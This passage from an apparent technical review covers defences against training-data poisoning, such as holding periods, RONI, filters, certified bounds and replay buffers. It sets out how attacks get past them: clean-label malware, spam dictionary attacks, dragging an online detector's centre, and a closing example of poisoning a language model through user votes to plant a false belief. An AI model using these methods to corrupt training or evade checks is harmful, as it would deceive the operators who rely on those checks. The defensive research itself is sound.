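A threshold works best if the engines make their mistakes independently, and they don't. Zhu and colleagues found a group of six engines, including BitDefender and ESET-NOD32, in which any two had nearly identical verdicts over time on an average of 98% of the files. If these six wrongly flag the same harmless file, it passes a threshold of four without a flag from any other engine. The 25 flags in the earlier example may also represent far fewer than 25 independent checks. The researchers suggest giving less weight to engines that duplicate each other.

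Some engines also tended to change their verdict within a week of another engine making the same change. This may mean that one vendor copies another, or that both use the same outside blacklist and one reacts more slowly. Either way, the number of flags can grow during a hold because one verdict is spreading, without any new independent evidence. An attacker who gets a false verdict into an influential engine or blacklist might benefit from a longer hold, because other engines would have time to adopt it. None of these studies tested for this kind of attack, since they all measured ordinary changes in verdicts.

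An attacker who wants malware to enter training as harmless has to keep the number of engines that flag it below the threshold until the final scan. With a threshold of 10, up to nine engines can flag the file without changing its label. The attacker can test the file privately first, because many vendors also sell desktop versions of their engines, but these tests are an imperfect guide to VirusTotal's results. When Zhu and colleagues compared 36 desktop engines with their VirusTotal versions, the two disagreed on 25% to 29% of the ransomware files on average. A longer hold also exposes the file to more engine updates. But a file made only to poison a detector never has to infect anyone, so vendors will probably have less reason to investigate it than they would for malware attacking their customers.

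The attacker may not need malware to poison the training data. In a clean-label attack, the attacker could put unusual code in a harmless program so that the detector learns to associate that code with safe software, then reuse the code in real malware.

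## Which tests can be run on data while they are held?

To catch a clean-label attack, the operator has to test the content of the held examples, not their labels. The operator can train a trial model with the examples and check whether it gets worse, or look for examples that differ too much from others with the same label.

Researchers developed these tests on fixed datasets, with no holding period. A hold should make some of them stronger, because several weeks of data from one source reveal more than a single example does.

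### What one email does to a spam filter

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence that discards emails that do large harm in training. They designed it for a spam filter called SpamBayes, which gives each word a score based on how often it appeared in spam and in legitimate training emails. SpamBayes then combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message and labels the message spam, legitimate or "unsure".

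The researchers first showed that a dictionary attack can ruin this filter. The attacker sends spam that contains tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter correctly learns that these emails are spam, but it also raises the spam score of every word in them, so legitimate emails that use the same words look like spam. When attack emails containing 90,000 common words from online discussion groups made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

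RONI tests each new email separately:

1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing training pool as a small training set, and 50 as a validation set.
2. Train one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the new email.
3. Count how many fewer legitimate emails in the validation set the second filter classifies correctly.
4. Do this for five random draws and average the losses.
5. Reject the new email if the average loss is above a threshold.

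Let $T_i$ be the training set in draw $i$, and let $h_i(T)$ be the number of legitimate validation emails that a filter trained on $T$ gets right in that draw. The impact of a new email $q$ is then

$$I(q)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(h_i(T_i)-h_i(T_i\cup\{q\})\bigr),$$

and the operator rejects $q$ if $I(q)>\tau$.

Nelson and colleagues tried this on seven versions of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, and on 120 ordinary spam emails. Training on an attack email reduced the filter's correct classifications by at least 6.8 on average, while training on an ordinary spam email reduced them by at most 4.4. Any threshold between these values would have caught all the attack emails without rejecting any of the ordinary ones.

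Suppose the operator sets $\tau$ at 5.5 and tests a held email. In the five draws, adding it reduces the filter's correct classifications by 7, 6, 8, 7 and 7. The average is 7.0, so the operator rejects the email. If the reductions had been 3, 5, 2, 4 and 3, the average would have been 3.4, and the email would have entered the training set.

Nelson and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They could look at both groups of emails before choosing a threshold, whereas an operator has to choose one before knowing what an attack looks like. They also reported false rejections only for spam, not for legitimate emails. A loss of 4.4 from a harmless message is large when the validation set has only 50 emails. Adding one email to a training set of 20 is a big change, which makes a real attack easy to see but also makes harmless emails look worse than they are.

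### Harm to an email that hasn't arrived yet

RONI failed completely against a focused attack, which targets one future message. In the researchers' example, a dishonest contractor wants a client's spam filter to block competing bids. The contractor sends the client spam that names the competitors, their products and their employees. Once the filter trains on this spam, it is more likely to block a bid that uses the same words.

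The attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the bid will say. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 legitimate emails, using 300 attack emails and an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target email, the attack still changed the filter's label for 60% of the targets.

RONI could not tell these attack emails from ordinary spam, because it measures harm to the classification of emails the operator already has, and a focused attack aims to get a future email misclassified. The same reasoning suggests that RONI would miss a backdoor unless some validation emails contain the trigger. The experiments in this section did not test this, because none used a backdoor.

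A hold can stop the focused attack, which the test cannot do. If the contractor sends the spam a week before the bids are due and the operator holds new data for 30 days, the bids will arrive before the filter has trained on any of the spam.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, adapted RONI to detect attacks on a single target. Their target-aware version trains trial models on small random subsets of the data and keeps only the subsets whose models classify the target correctly. It then adds one suspect example to each subset, retrains, and checks the target again. If the share of models that now misclassify the target exceeds a threshold, the operator rejects the example. The operator repeats the test over the data several times, lowering the threshold each time, to remove the most obvious poison first.

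This test works only if the operator knows the target and its correct label. Suciu and colleagues assume the operator learns both from a misclassification that somebody has already noticed, so the test is more useful for tracing poison after an attack than for screening. During a hold, an operator could use it only for targets it can name in advance. For example, a mail provider could keep a list of messages that must never go to the spam folder and test each new email against all of them.

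The researchers tested both versions against their own attack, StingRay, an example of the clean-label attack on malware detectors. StingRay starts with harmless apps that resemble the malicious target and adds a few of the target's features, such as its requested permissions, to each. It discards any altered app that would noticeably harm the detector by itself. Each remaining app changes the detector only slightly, but together they can make it accept the target.

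The team built more than 19,000 such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal to see whether they would get the label the attacker wants. Of the 11,847 apps whose originals still counted as harmless, 89% also counted as harmless after the change, so waiting for a new scan probably would not have stopped most of them.

RONI and its target-aware version did poorly against StingRay:

| System under attack | Attacks that succeeded with no defence | Successful attacks undone by RONI | Successful attacks undone by target-aware RONI | Performance left after target-aware RONI |
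|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android malware detector | 50% | 0% | 15% | 98% |
| Predictor of software exploits | 6% | 0% | 40% | 67% |
| Predictor of data breaches | 34% | did not finish | 20% | 96% |

The last column compares the screened model with one that was never attacked. For the exploit predictor, screening did much more damage than the attack, which had left the model's overall performance unchanged. The attack also succeeded in 70% of attempts on an image classifier, but the team could not run either test on it because trying each threshold would have required training more than 50,000 neural networks.

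The zeros in the table may slightly understate how well RONI works. Suciu and colleagues assumed that the operator had no trusted examples, so they used a version of RONI that tests the data against itself. On the malware detector, they could also use only the 97 successful attacks for which RONI finished running. But a trusted validation set probably wouldn't have changed much, because StingRay checks each example's effect before using it.

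### Testing everything from one source together

If each poisoned example does too little harm to notice, the operator can test many examples together. The difficulty is choosing groups that concentrate the poisoned examples. In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues group examples by source, such as the sensor, social media account or credit card account that produced them. They reason that an attacker can usually control only some sources.

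Let $D$ be the whole untrusted batch, $D_i$ the part of it from source $i$, and $A(\cdot)$ the accuracy on a reference set of a model trained on the data in the brackets. The operator removes source $i$ if

$$A(D\setminus D_i) > A(D),$$

which means that the model does better without that source. The operator then repeats the test for the next source, using whatever data remain. This takes about two training runs per source, compared with at least one per example for RONI.

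A holding period suits this method well. A sensor that sends one reading a day provides only one example to test on arrival, but 30 after a month. The operator also needs a record of sources that attackers can't forge, which Baracaldo and colleagues assume exists.

They compared their method with an improved version of RONI on artificial two-class data. In the table, 50% accuracy is no better than chance, and the last column gives the accuracy of a model trained without poison.

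| Examples per device | Compromised devices | No defence | Improved RONI | Grouping by source | No poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 90.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 72.8% | 93.0% |

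Grouping helped most when the attack was severe. With 30% of devices compromised, RONI was almost useless, while grouping recovered about half of the lost accuracy. With only 10% compromised and 50 examples per device, grouping did worse than no defence, probably because it removed honest devices. The rule removes a source after any drop in accuracy, however small, so it can remove an honest device by chance, and the model then loses all 50 of that device's examples. Baracaldo and colleagues acknowledge that groups must be small enough that such mistakes don't do great damage. Requiring a minimum drop before removing a source might also help, but they did not try that.

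The method also needs a fairly large reference set. In another experiment on the artificial data, with 1,000 training examples, it was no better than having no defence until the operator had at least 120 trusted examples, and it was close to perfect with about 280. In a test on handwritten digits, 90 trusted examples were enough, but the training set had only 120 examples, so the operator could almost have trained on the trusted ones alone.

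Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version for operators with no trusted data. Testing a batch on its own records can fail because those records may contain the same faults, so they divide each source's examples between a training half and a test half, and leave a source out of both halves while judging it. In their small simulation, a model trained on all the data scored 82%. Removing the poisoned source from the training half alone lowered the score to 78%, because the test half still contained that source's wrong answers, so the operator would have kept the poisoned data. Removing the source from both halves raised the score to 93%, which revealed the poisoning.

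In the main experiments, compromised devices sent only poisoned data, and honest devices sent none. A real attacker could mix poisoned data with good data or spread small amounts of it across many accounts. The researchers also assume that sources do not work together, and they leave coordinated attacks to future work.

### Looking for examples that don't fit

Training a trial model for every example or source takes time. A quicker test is to measure how far each example is from others with the same label and filter out those that are too far away.

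Each example is a list of numbers, called features, such as word counts for an email. Let $x$ be the features of an example with label $y$, and let $\mu_y$ be the average of all examples with that label, called the class centre. The simplest filter admits the example only if

$$\lVert x-\mu_y\rVert_2\le r_y,$$

so that it lies within a distance $r_y$ of its class centre. This filter treats every direction alike. The slab filter looks only along the line between the two class centres, where a shift is most likely to confuse the classes. With $\mu_{-y}$ as the centre of the other class, it admits the example if

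$$\bigl|\langle x-\mu_y,\;\mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle\bigr|\le s_y .$$

Suppose a malware detector uses two features. Harmless files have their centre at (1, 1) and malicious files at (5, 1), and the operator sets $r_y=4$ and $s_y=8$. A file labelled harmless arrives with features (1, 9). The distance filter rejects it because it lies 8 units from the harmless centre, but the slab filter would accept it because its slab value is 0. Another file labelled harmless has features (4, 1). It passes the distance filter because it lies 3 units from the harmless centre, but its slab value is 12, so the slab filter rejects it as too close to the malicious class. An operator can use both filters together.

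A nearest-neighbour filter rejects an example if, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour is too far away. This works better than measuring distance from the class centre when a class has several separate clusters, such as spam about loans and spam about medicines, because the centre may lie in the empty space between them.

Filters of this kind work well against attackers who don't account for them. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (2018), Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues poisoned 20% of a spam classifier's training data, which raised its error rate from 11.2% to 19.5%. When they first removed every email that was too far from its neighbours in a trusted set, the error rate was 11.4%. On images of the digits 1 and 7, the same amount of poison raised the error rate from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter reduced it to 7.9%.

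Paudice and colleagues used trusted sets as large as their training sets, with 200 emails each for the spam filter and 800 images each for the digits. Their attack chose the most damaging examples without trying to make them look normal. They found that a cruder attack, which only changes the labels of ordinary examples, was much harder to detect.

The operator chooses how much to reject by setting the thresholds. Researchers often set them so that the filter removes a fixed share of each class, such as 5%. Such a filter rejects that share of every batch, so it discards clean data even when nobody is attacking.

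### What filtering can guarantee

Testing a filter against known attacks doesn't show how well it would work against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) looked for an upper limit on the damage that any attack could do to a model trained on the filtered data. They assumed that the attacker knows the filter, the training method and all the clean data, and can add poisoned examples but not change existing ones.

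Suppose there are $n$ clean examples, and the attacker adds $\epsilon n$ poisoned ones, so that $\epsilon=0.03$ means 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. Let $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ be the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on one example. Training chooses the parameters with the lowest total loss, so the trained model's total loss can be no higher than that of any other model $\theta$ on the same data. For that other model, the operator can calculate the loss on the clean examples. The operator doesn't know the poisoned examples, but none of them can cause more loss than the worst example the filter would admit. The trained model's total loss, divided by $n$, is therefore at most

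$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y),$$

where $F$ is the set of examples that can pass the filter. This holds for every $\theta$, so the researchers search for the one that makes $U(\theta)$ smallest. If the result is small, no attack that passes the filter can do much harm. The search also produces a strong attack, which indicates how close the limit is to the worst that could really happen.

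The guarantee is approximate. It holds only if the model's loss on new data is close to its loss on the clean training data, and if the filter does not remove clean examples the model needs. It covers only average error, so a model can satisfy it and still fail on one chosen target. It also applies only to models with a convex loss, which excludes neural networks.

Steinhardt and colleagues applied the method to a linear classifier, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, trained on data that had passed the distance and slab filters. They first assumed that the filters used the true class centres. On pictures of the digits 1 and 7, they certified that the error rate would be at most 7% even with 30% poison. On a set of dog and fish pictures, the limit was 10%. The worst attack they found on either dataset caused an error rate of only 4%.

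Text was much easier to attack. With only 3% poison, their attack on a collection of 25,000 reviews raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the filters still used the true class centres. The classifier used nearly 90,000 words as features, most of them irrelevant to whether a review was positive, so the attacker could change an example a great deal without moving it far from its class centre. A filter that protects one kind of data may not protect another.

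A real operator also does not know the true class centres, and may have to estimate them from data that include the poison. With up to 5% poison, the researchers could still certify both image datasets as safe. With 30% poison, an attack raised the error rate from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. The poison shifted the estimated centres, which rotated the slab, so the filter accepted examples it should have rejected.

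An operator that holds data back can avoid this by calculating the centres from the reference set, or from data it admitted earlier, and never from the batch it is testing. The centres may then be slightly out of date because of concept drift, but poison in the new batch can't move them.

Calculating $U(\theta)$ has a similar limitation, because it needs data the operator knows is clean. Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for comparing filters at the design stage, not as a guarantee about a deployed model.

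### Poison that looks ordinary

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed attacks to get past filters and tested them against five filters. Three were the distance, slab and nearest-neighbour filters. The fourth looked for examples outside the main directions in which the data vary, and the fifth removed examples that a model trained on the whole batch fitted badly. Each filter removed 5% of the examples in each class.

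The attacks relied on two ideas. The first was to place many poisoned examples close together, so that a nearest-neighbour filter comparing examples within the same batch would classify the whole cluster as normal. The second was to use a computer to search for the most harmful examples within the filters' limits. The distance and slab filters have fixed limits once the centres are known, so an attacker can calculate exactly how extreme an example can be and still pass.

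With 3% poison, these attacks raised a spam filter's error rate from 3% to 24% and the error rate on the reviews from 12% to 29%. None of the older attacks tested got past the data filters, so a defence that stops published attacks may still fail against someone who has studied it.

The results also agree with the earlier guarantees. One of the new attacks had almost no effect on the digits 1 and 7, where Steinhardt and colleagues had certified that small amounts of poison could do little harm. The same attack raised the error rate on the dogs and fish from 1% to 8%.

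The researchers consider the distance filter essential, because without it an attacker could place examples arbitrarily far away and change the model as much as they liked. The slab filter reduced the damage by a few more percentage points. The nearest-neighbour filter and the one based on directions contributed almost nothing. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately but designed their attacks to evade all five at once, so combining the filters would probably not have helped much.

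A nearest-neighbour filter should be harder to evade if it looks for neighbours only in a trusted reference set, because poisoned examples then can't make one another look normal. Paudice and colleagues built such a filter but did not test it against an attacker trying to evade it. Koh and colleagues tested such an attacker, but their filter looked for neighbours within the poisoned batch. A careful attacker could still get past a filter with a trusted set by placing each poisoned example close to a trusted one, though this would limit the harm the examples could do.

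Koh and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew the training method, the clean training data and even the examples on which the model would later be tested. Few outsiders know that much, and attackers who know less can succeed far less often. In the StingRay experiments on the malware detector, an attacker who knew everything succeeded half the time, while one who knew only 20% or 60% of the detector's features succeeded at most 12% of the time. For that detector, keeping the features secret worked better than either version of RONI. But Steinhardt and colleagues warn against relying on secrecy, because a determined attacker can often work out the details of a system.

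The filters also ran without human help. Koh and colleagues note that a poisoned example may pass them and still look strange to an expert. For instance, an email made of unrelated words can have normal word counts. A holding period gives somebody time to read a sample of the emails, though not all of them.

### Letting other days judge the data

All of the filters above ignore the order in which the examples in a batch arrived. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, in *Casting out Demons* (2008), used that order to clean the training data for a network anomaly detector, which learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. If the training data contain an attack, the detector learns that the attack is normal.

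One method divides the training data into short periods and trains a small model, called a micro-model, on each. Every micro-model examines all the training data, and the models vote on whether each item looks normal. An attack that lasted only a few periods has influenced only a few micro-models, so the others can outvote them. Wang and Feizi's method, described in the introduction, differs in that models from different periods vote on the final answers and no data are removed.

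Suppose an operator holds network traffic for 30 days and trains one micro-model per day. An attack that ran for five days may look normal to the five models from those days, but the other 25 can still flag it, and the operator removes it. If the attack ran for 16 days, most of the models would have learned to accept it, and it would stay in the training set.

Shorter periods confine an attack to a smaller share of the models, but if the periods are too short, each model is trained on too little normal traffic and flags traffic that is merely uncommon. The operator also needs accurate timestamps.

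Concept drift can also cause the vote to remove legitimate data. If a company introduces a new program five days before the end of the hold, the other 25 models have not been trained on its traffic, so they vote to remove it as they would an attack. Holding the data longer solves this only if the program remains in use for more than half of the holding period.

Cretu and colleagues designed the method for attacks that happen to be in the traffic, whether or not they were meant as poisoning. Suciu and colleagues later tested it against StingRay. On the data-breach predictor, whose features include records of activity over time, it undid 55% of the successful attacks and left the model with 91% of its performance. On the exploit predictor, it found the poisoned examples but undid none of the attacks, and it flagged so many real exploits that the model kept only a third of its performance. On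 the Android detector, it rejected the entire training set. The method therefore seems best suited to data that have a regular pattern over time.

### Which tests need a model trained on the suspect data

Some of these tests can begin as soon as an example arrives, but others have to wait until the operator has enough held data to train on.

| Test | What the operator needs first | Does it train a model on held data? |
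|---|---|---|
| RONI | Trusted examples | Yes, on one held example at a time |
| Target-aware RONI | The attacker's target and its correct label | Yes, on one suspect example at a time |
| Grouping by source | Reliable records of sources, and usually a reference set | Yes, on the whole batch, with and without each source |
| Distance and slab filters | Class centres, preferably from a reference set | No |
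| Nearest-neighbour filter | Examples to compare with, preferably a reference set | No |
| Removing examples that a model fits badly | Enough data to train a model | Yes, on the whole batch |
| Voting by time periods | Accurate timestamps | Yes, on each period separately |

Training on suspect data is not dangerous in itself, since the operator can delete the trial model after the test, but the poison may influence the model that is supposed to detect it. This risk is clearest for the filter that removes examples the model fits badly. If an attack succeeds, the model has learned to fit the poisoned examples, so they may no longer stand out. Koh and colleagues were able to design poisoned examples that the corrupted model would fit well.

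Grouping data by source partly avoids this problem, because the operator compares the full model with one trained without the source being tested. But poison from every other source remains in both models. In another experiment, with 100 examples per device, Baracaldo and colleagues found that neither their method nor RONI improved the model's accuracy once attackers controlled half of the devices. They suggest starting with a model trained only on trusted data and adding one source at a time, which would keep the other sources' poison out of the comparison, but they did not test this.

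## How can a model that keeps learning hold data back?

An online learner has no holding period unless the operator builds one, usually by collecting new examples in a buffer. If the learner's current state also determines which examples it accepts, each accepted example affects which ones it accepts next. An attacker can start with examples that the learner barely accepts, wait for them to change it, and then send slightly worse ones.

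### Dragging the centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly an attacker can corrupt a simple online learner. Their detector protects a web server by learning what normal requests look like. It represents each request as a point and keeps a centre $c$, which is an average of past requests, and a fixed radius $r$. A new request $x$ raises an alarm if

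$$\lVert x-c\rVert>r .$$

Otherwise the detector accepts the request and moves the centre slightly towards it:

$$c'=c+\frac{1}{n}(x-c).$$

The number $n$ is the size of the detector's memory. The larger it is, the less one request matters.

Suppose an attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request that lies outside the boundary. The attacker can't alter stored data but can send new requests. Kloft and Laskov prove that the best choice is a request on the boundary, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts it, and the centre moves by $r/n$. The boundary moves too, so the next poisoned request can lie further out. If the attacker sends all the traffic, $i$ poisoned requests move the centre by $i/n$ radii. With $n=1{,}000$, moving the centre by three radii takes 3,000 requests.

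The centre of a detector that never discarded old data would be much harder to move. It would shift by at most $\ln(1+i/n)$ radii, so moving it by three radii would take about 19,000 requests. But such a detector adapts more and more slowly to concept drift, which defeats the purpose of online learning.

Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing whichever stored request was most similar to the new one, which should keep the memory varied. The attack still progressed at a steady rate. In a test on real web traffic with a memory of 250 requests, an attacker who controlled all the new data needed fewer than 90 poisoned requests to get any of 20 exploits accepted.

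### How ordinary traffic pulls the centre back

A real attacker shares the server with other users, whose requests pull the centre back towards its original position. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the traffic and $D$ the distance the centre has moved, in radii. On average, a poisoned request moves the centre forward by $1/n$ radii, and an ordinary one moves it back by $D/n$. The two effects balance when

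$$\nu=(1-\nu)D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

On average, the centre never moves further than this, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move it by about 0.05 radii. By the same formula, an attacker who needs to move the centre by $D$ radii must control at least $D/(1+D)$ of the traffic.

To apply this to real attacks, Kloft and Laskov used 2,950 ordinary requests recorded at a German research institute and 69 attacks from 20 classes. They trained the detector on 1,000 ordinary requests and set the radius so that 0.1% of ordinary requests would raise a false alarm. They then measured how far each class of attack lay outside the boundary and calculated the share of traffic it would need. The shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%, though the paper's text gives a looser range of 5% to 20%.

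They checked the formula by simulating one of these attacks, an exploit for Microsoft's IIS web server. The exploit lay 0.179 radii outside the boundary, for which the formula gives a threshold of 15.2% of the traffic. The attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

Kloft and Laskov point out that generating so much traffic on a busy site would be expensive. The same percentages protect a quiet server much less. If it receives 100 ordinary requests an hour, an attacker can reach 16% by sending about 19 more an hour.

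### Caching a day of traffic

The calculation above assumes that the detector keeps accepting every ordinary request. In practice, as the centre moves, some ordinary requests fall outside the boundary. They raise false alarms and no longer pull the centre back, so the attack can speed up.

Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit $\alpha$ on the false-alarm rate. If the rate exceeds it, the operator restores a safe earlier version of the detector and stops updating for a time. The average shift is then at most

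$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)} .$$

They chose a limit of 0.5%, five times the normal rate, because small attacks would not trigger it. With this limit, the formula guarantees that the IIS attack will fail on average if the attacker controls less than about 14.8% of the traffic, compared with 15.2% under the simpler assumption. The limit keeps an attack from speeding up, but it doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who controls 16% of the traffic.

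The operator also needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new data for a period such as 24 hours, until there are enough for a confident estimate, and only then applying them to the detector. If the rate is too high, the operator doesn't update the detector. This is a holding period followed by a check, but they describe the caching in one short passage and did not test it.

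The time needed to tell a false-alarm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5% depends on the traffic. Among 500 ordinary requests, the lower rate produces an average of 0.5 false alarms and the higher rate 2.5, so chance could easily hide the difference. Among 20,000 requests, the averages are 20 and 100. A busy server might receive that many requests within an hour, while a quiet one would need much longer than a day. Somebody also has to determine which alarms are false, unless the operator measures the rate on a set of requests known to be normal.

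The cache alone would do little to stop the attack. While the detector is unchanged, all poisoned requests must lie inside the original boundary. If each day's accepted requests then replace the detector's whole memory, the first update moves the centre by $\nu$ radii on average. The attacker can start from there the next day, so the second update brings the total to $\nu+\nu^2$, and later updates approach the old limit of $\nu/(1-\nu)$. An attacker with 16% of the traffic would reach 0.16 radii after one day, which is too little for the IIS exploit, and 0.186 after two days, which is enough, so by this calculation caching without a test delays the attack by one day.

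The test therefore matters most, and the cache makes it safer to run. While the old detector stays in use, the operator can update a copy with the held requests, measure the copy's false-alarm rate, and delete the copy if the rate is too high. However, an attacker can spread the poison over many updates to keep each change small. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists this as a subject for future research.

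### Drift that looks like an attack

Concept drift also raises the false-alarm rate, so a rule that stops updates whenever the rate is high can block the data the detector needs to learn from.

Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, in *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, propose a test to separate concept drift from backdoor poisoning before retraining. They add random noise to an example many times, at several strengths, and measure how much the model's score for "malware" changes. Let $m_k$ be the average score at noise strength $k$, and $m_0$ the score without noise. The measure is

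$$100\times\left|\frac{m_k-m_0}{m_0}\right| .$$

The researchers expect the score to change most for an example with a backdoor trigger, because the noise can destroy the trigger and reverse the model's decision. The score should change less for an example that merely reflects drift, and least for a familiar one. Noise that is too weak leaves the trigger intact, while noise that is too strong changes the score a great deal for every example. They tried the method on a network intrusion detector and an Android malware detector, and they describe the preliminary results as strong signals.

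The noise test relies on the assumption that the model has already learned the backdoor. A clean model doesn't respond to the trigger, so the test has nothing to detect when the first poisoned batch arrives. An operator could get around this by training a trial copy on the held batch and testing that copy. This would work only if the batch contained enough poison for the copy to learn the backdoor.

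### Attackers who watch the model

An online attacker can look at the model's latest behaviour before choosing the next poisoned example. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates an upper limit on the damage this attacker can do. It assumes that the attacker sees every update and that each new example is poisoned with a fixed probability.

Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $\theta'$ the parameters after the next update, and $\ell(\theta)$ the damage at $\theta$. The researchers look for a function $\lambda$ and a number $C$ such that, for all parameters and all poisoned examples the attacker could send,

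$$\ell(\theta)\le C+\lambda(\theta)-\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] .$$

Each update's $\theta'$ is the next update's $\theta$, so nearly all the $\lambda$ terms cancel when we add up the inequality over many updates. The average damage in the long run is therefore at most $C$. The researchers then search for the function that gives the smallest $C$.

Their defences add noise to the updates or use regularisation, which pulls the parameters towards zero, much as ordinary requests pull the detector's centre back. Neither defence holds any data back. The researchers tested the method on simple classifiers for three image collections, with 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, and none of their attacks did more damage than the calculated limit. They also applied it to a small reward model, which learns from human ratings to score a language model's answers. Badly chosen training settings left this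 model vulnerable. They leave deep neural networks to future work.

A holding period would make this attacker's work harder, because the attacker would see each example's effect only after the example was released. The limit should still apply if the model later trains on the held examples one at a time, since the attacker would know less than the calculation assumes. But the calculation doesn't account for the delay, so it can't show how much a hold would help.

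### One buffer for raw data and one for trusted data

A model normally learns nothing from data while they are held back. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Continual Learning on Noisy Data Streams via Self-Purified Replay*, found a way to use the held examples without trusting their labels.

They worked on image classifiers that learn a few classes at a time. Such models tend to forget earlier classes, so operators often keep a small store of old examples and train on them again, which is called replay. If some stored labels are wrong, replay makes the forgetting worse. Self-Purified Replay therefore uses two stores, a delay buffer for everything that arrives and a purified buffer for examples whose labels are probably right:

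1. Put new images and their labels in the delay buffer until it is full. It held 300 images in the tests on handwritten digits (MNIST) and 500 in those on small photographs (CIFAR-10).
2. Train a separate network on these images without their labels. It sees two altered versions of each image, such as a cropped one and a recoloured one, and learns to give them similar features. This is a form of self-supervised learning.
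3. Compare the features of all images with the same label, and give each image a score for how central it is to the group.
4. Use the scores to estimate the probability that each label is right, and admit images to the purified buffer with that probability.
5. Train the main network on the images in both buffers, again without labels, and empty the delay buffer.
6. When the model has to classify something, make a copy of the main network and train the copy on the purified buffer, this time with labels.

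The score in step 3 is high for an image that resembles other high-scoring images. If $a_{vu}$ is the similarity between images $v$ and $u$, the scores satisfy

$$s_v=\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_u a_{vu}\,s_u ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. Suppose four images have the label "cat", but one shows a dog. The three cats have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.1 to the dog. The dog's score is then about a sixth of each cat's, so the filter will probably keep it out.

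Kim and colleagues replaced some labels with random wrong ones and measured accuracy after the model had learned all the classes. The table compares their method with an ordinary replay buffer and the best rival method at each noise level.

| Data and share of wrong labels | Ordinary buffer | Best rival | Self-Purified Replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 20% | 58.6% | 80.6% | 85.4% |
| MNIST, 40% | 41.8% | 72.9% | 86.7% |
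| MNIST, 60% | 27.2% | 60.3% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 19.6% | 30.1% | 43.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 18.5% | 25.5% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 16.8% | 21.1% | 40.0% |

The best competing method on MNIST even had 1,000 extra examples with correct labels. When 60% of the labels were wrong, the filter removed 93% of the label noise on MNIST's digits but only 54% on CIFAR-10's photographs. About 27% of the labels in the purified CIFAR-10 buffer would therefore still be wrong.

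The researchers estimate that using the delay buffer in step 5 also raised accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points on MNIST and 3.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with training on the purified buffer alone. Holding data back may therefore reduce accuracy less than it seems to, if the model can learn something from the examples before anyone has verified their labels.

The filter lowered accuracy when there was little to remove. On MNIST with no wrong labels, the method scored 85.5% with the filter and 88.9% without it. On WebVision, a collection of web images with real labelling errors, accuracy fell from 48% to 40% with the filter. The filter did worst on classes with very varied images. For "Spiral", accuracy fell from 23% to 9%, probably because these images have no clear centre and the filter rejected good examples.

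Kim and colleagues designed the method for accidental labelling errors and did not test it against an attacker. It assumes that correctly labelled images form the largest group in each class. An attacker could make mislabelled images the largest group by sending many similar ones with the same wrong label. The delay buffer also empties when full, not after a fixed time, so an attacker who sends a lot of data shortens the hold and takes up more of the buffer. A minimum holding time and a limit on the number of examples from each source would reduce this risk.

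Clean-label attacks are a more basic problem because the main network trains on every image in the delay buffer, including those the filter rejects, so the poison still reaches it. To protect against these attacks, an operator would have to leave the delay buffer out of step 5 and give up the extra accuracy.

The tests also show that an outside model isn't always better at screening held data. Kim and colleagues tried a filter that used features from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This network had learned nothing from the suspect data, yet when 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the purified buffer ended up with a higher share of wrong labels than the incoming data. The network trained on the held images did far better.

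### Holding votes from users

Companies also update language models periodically with feedback from users, who vote answers up or down. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows how one ordinary user could exploit this.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to claim that an invented animal, the "wag", exists. In a single prompt, the attacker asks an ordinary question about wags and tells the model to flip a coin, then say that wags exist if it lands on heads and that they don't if it lands on tails. The attacker upvotes the answers in which the model says wags exist and downvotes the others. If the company trains on these votes, the model can learn to make the claim without the coin flip.

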